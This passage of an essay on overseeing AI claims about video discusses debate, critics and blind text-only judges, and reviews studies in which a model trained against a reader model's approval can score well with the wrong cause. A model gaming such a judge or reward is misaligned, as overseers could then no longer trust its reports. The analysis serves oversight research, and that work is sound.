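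To test a judge on an order claim, a tester could swap two events in the video and see whether the verdict changes. Claim 2, that the brush caused the fall, is harder to test this way because the dry and oily shelves look the same from the front, so the tester would have nothing to edit. Adding a hand that pushes the box would make the claim visibly false, but that would only test whether the judge detects hands.

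### What a debater can quote

The debates about articles worked partly because the judge could rely on the quotations, which a program can check by matching their characters against the article. A program can also confirm that a clip is an unaltered part of a recording, and an overseer who watches the clip can then see the event. But a judge who reads only text needs somebody to describe the clip, and matching characters can't confirm that the description is accurate.

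In a debate about an article, a debater may be able to quote a sentence that states the cause, such as "the box fell because a forklift hit the rack", and a reading test treats the article as true. An overseer who can watch clips of a warehouse recording has no such sentence to rely on. One debater can present clips of the forklift brushing the rack at 0:12–0:14 and the box falling at 0:15–0:16. The other can accept both and still argue that the box had been sliding since 0:08, because neither clip contains the causal link they disagree about.

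Speech in the video is a partial exception. If a worker shouts "The forklift knocked it off!", a debater can quote the transcript. But the quotation proves only that the worker said so, and he may have inferred the cause from the order of events.

A debate could still help with claim 2 by bringing up the sliding explanation, which a single model might never mention. The judge could then ask what observation would distinguish the two explanations, such as a side view of the box at 0:11. If no such view exists, the judge should withhold judgment, which isn't possible in a debate that must end with a winner. Adhikari and Lapata's judge could reject both answers on multiple-choice questions, but only to indicate that another option was correct, not that the evidence left the question open.

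Their method also starts a debate only when two models disagree. If both models assume that a box fell because a forklift touched the rack, they will give the same answer and no debate will test that assumption.

### Critics whose claims the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A strong model solved a programming or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

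Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The score averages F1 for correct and incorrect solutions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro argued and Gemini 3 Flash judged, for example, the gain was 14.0 points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added almost nothing.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's view. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of correct verdicts that included the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Because the pairs with a weaker critic also had less checking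 by the judge, these five pairs can't show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more.

A blind judge can meet the second condition only for claims it can check in text. If a critic says that the reported segments 0:12–0:14 and 0:13–0:16 overlap, the judge can confirm it. If the critic says that the box was already leaning at 0:11, the judge can only decide whether to trust the critic. An overseer who can open clips can check that claim in a second. For such an overseer, I would ask a second model for one objection with a timestamp before running a full debate, though nobody in these experiments tested this on video.

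### A reader who sees only the chain

*From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) uses a blind reader to score explanations of video. In its task, Causal Chain Generation, a model receives a video, a start event and an end event, and must list the events that lead from one to the other. In one film, the start event is somebody taking a selfie and the end event is a groundhog being hit by a hiking stick.

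The researchers built reference chains for 20 silent animated films and for a larger set of two-minute movie clips. They had a language model draw a graph of causes from people's written descriptions of each video, then reviewed the graph and extracted chains from it. The graph covers physical causes, motives, emotional reactions and enabling conditions, so the released strap could belong in a chain that ends with the box falling.

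Their main test of a chain, Causal-QA, asks a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, multiple-choice questions about it. The reader sees the chain a model wrote and nothing of the video. Suppose the reference chain for the warehouse runs from the strap coming off, through the brush and a swaying rack, to the fall. A question might be "What made the rack sway?", with the forklift as the right answer and "cannot be determined from the chain" as one of five options. Another language model writes the questions, and each has to pass three filters:

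1. The reader answers it correctly from the full reference chain.
2. The reader doesn't answer it correctly with no chain at all.
3. The reader doesn't answer it correctly from the start and end events alone.

The second filter removes the question if the reader guesses that forklifts make racks sway. Two people checked the surviving questions by answering 150 of them from the reference chains. They got 94.2% right on average, so the questions are clear to someone who has the right chain. Nobody measured how well people would write such chains from the videos.

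The table gives the percentage of questions the reader answered correctly from different models' chains.

| Source of the chain | Movie clips | Silent films |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with only the start and end events | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| The same with subtitles but no video | 20.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to copy reference chains | 24.6 | 19.3 |
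| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with the full reward | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rewarded for format and answers only | 37.8 | 26.0 |

Scores can fall below the 20% expected from guessing because the filters removed questions that this reader could answer without a chain. The filters also favour the reference chains, because they kept only questions that this reader could answer from the reference wording. The reader might not be able to answer from a correct chain in different words, so the low scores may overstate how much the models miss. The closed models in the table are small, and the largest might do better.

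On movie clips, a language model given subtitles but no video nearly matched Qwen3.5-9B, which received both. Much of the causal information evidently came from the dialogue, where characters may say why they do things. The silent films are therefore the better test of whether a model can infer causes from images.

### Training for the reader's approval

Ghermi and colleagues also used the reader to train Qwen3.5-9B. The model writes several chains for the same video, and each receives a reward:

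reward = correct format + similarity to the reference chain + share of the reader's answers that are correct

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Similarity compares the meaning of the events in order, so a paraphrase can score well but a chain in the wrong order loses points.

Each part of the reward mainly improved the score it was based on. Without the similarity part, the share of correct answers on movie clips rose to 37.8%, but the chains resembled the references less than they did after training with the full reward. To check that the gains weren't specific to the reader, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, which wasn't used in the reward, rate the chains from 0 to 5. On movie clips, the average rating rose from 2.59 to 2.83 after the model learned to copy reference chains, and to 2.92 after further training with the full reward. Most of the improvement therefore came before the reader was used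 in training. The ratings don't cover the version trained without the similarity part.

A high-scoring chain contains the facts in the reference chain, but the reference may have the wrong cause. In the oily shelf example, an annotator who watched from the front could easily write that the forklift made the rack sway and the swaying tipped the box. A model that repeated this would get full marks, while one that correctly said the box had been sliding would lose marks. The models also give a time for each event, but neither score checks these times against the video, so even when a chain scores well, an overseer who opens the clips may not find the events there.

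An overseer with a new recording can't compute either score, because nobody has written a reference chain for it. If a trustworthy person had written one, the overseer could read that instead. Ghermi and colleagues try a selection method that needs no reference. The model writes several chains, each with its own questions, and the system keeps the chain whose questions agree best with the reader's answers. Choosing from sixteen chains raised the share of correct answers on a subset of movie clips from 27.5% to 29.9%. The method favours clear, consistent chains, and such a chain would do just as well if it gave the wrong cause.

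### Auditing the four warehouse claims

The table lists what an overseer who can open clips could do about each claim from the warehouse, and what they would still have to assume.

| Claim | Available check | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brush came before the fall | Step through 0:11–0:17 and find the end of the contact and the box's first movement | The footage is continuous, and tipping counts as part of the fall or doesn't, as agreed beforehand |
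| 2. The brush caused the fall | Look for earlier movement of the box and for people behind the rack, find a side view, inspect the shelf | The shock reached the box, and the box was not already on its way down |
| 3. The released strap made the fall possible | Confirm that the strap was fastened across this box before 0:05 and watch it go slack | The fastened strap would have held the box against the shock |
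| 4. With the strap fastened, the box would have stayed | Weigh the box, test the strap, repeat the brush with the strap on | The test matches the original conditions, and nobody would have acted differently |

A blind judge can compare the reported intervals for claim 1, but has to trust that both boundaries are accurate to within half a second. Giving a second model the frames from 0:11 to 0:17, without the claim, and asking where the forklift and the box are in each one would help. The reversal test can then show whether a model's stated order depends on the frames. The judge still has to assume that the two models haven't made the same mistake, and that is a real risk when both tend to report that boxes fall after forklifts touch racks.

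For claim 2, the judge could have one model argue that the brush made the box fall and another argue that the box was sliding. The judge should ignore how vivid each account is and ask each model what it would expect to see from the side at 0:11. If another camera recorded that moment, a model that hasn't read the debate can describe the footage. If none did, the judge could ask for an inspection of the shelf, and should withhold judgment until there is a result. Accepting the claim after an inspection would still mean assuming that the shelf hadn't changed since the box fell.

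Claim 3 combines an event with a statement about what the strap could do. A model can describe the strap before and after 0:05, but the judge has to trust that description. The judge can still catch a contradiction without the footage. If a model concedes that the box might have fallen with the strap on, it can no longer maintain claim 3 or claim 4.

Not seeing the video hurts the judge least on claim 4, because watching it wouldn't settle the claim either. If an inspector reports that the strap breaks at 100 newtons and that holding this box would have taken 60, a text-only judge can compare the two figures as well as anyone. It has to assume that the figures were right for the strap and the box that day, and that no worker behind the rack was about to push.
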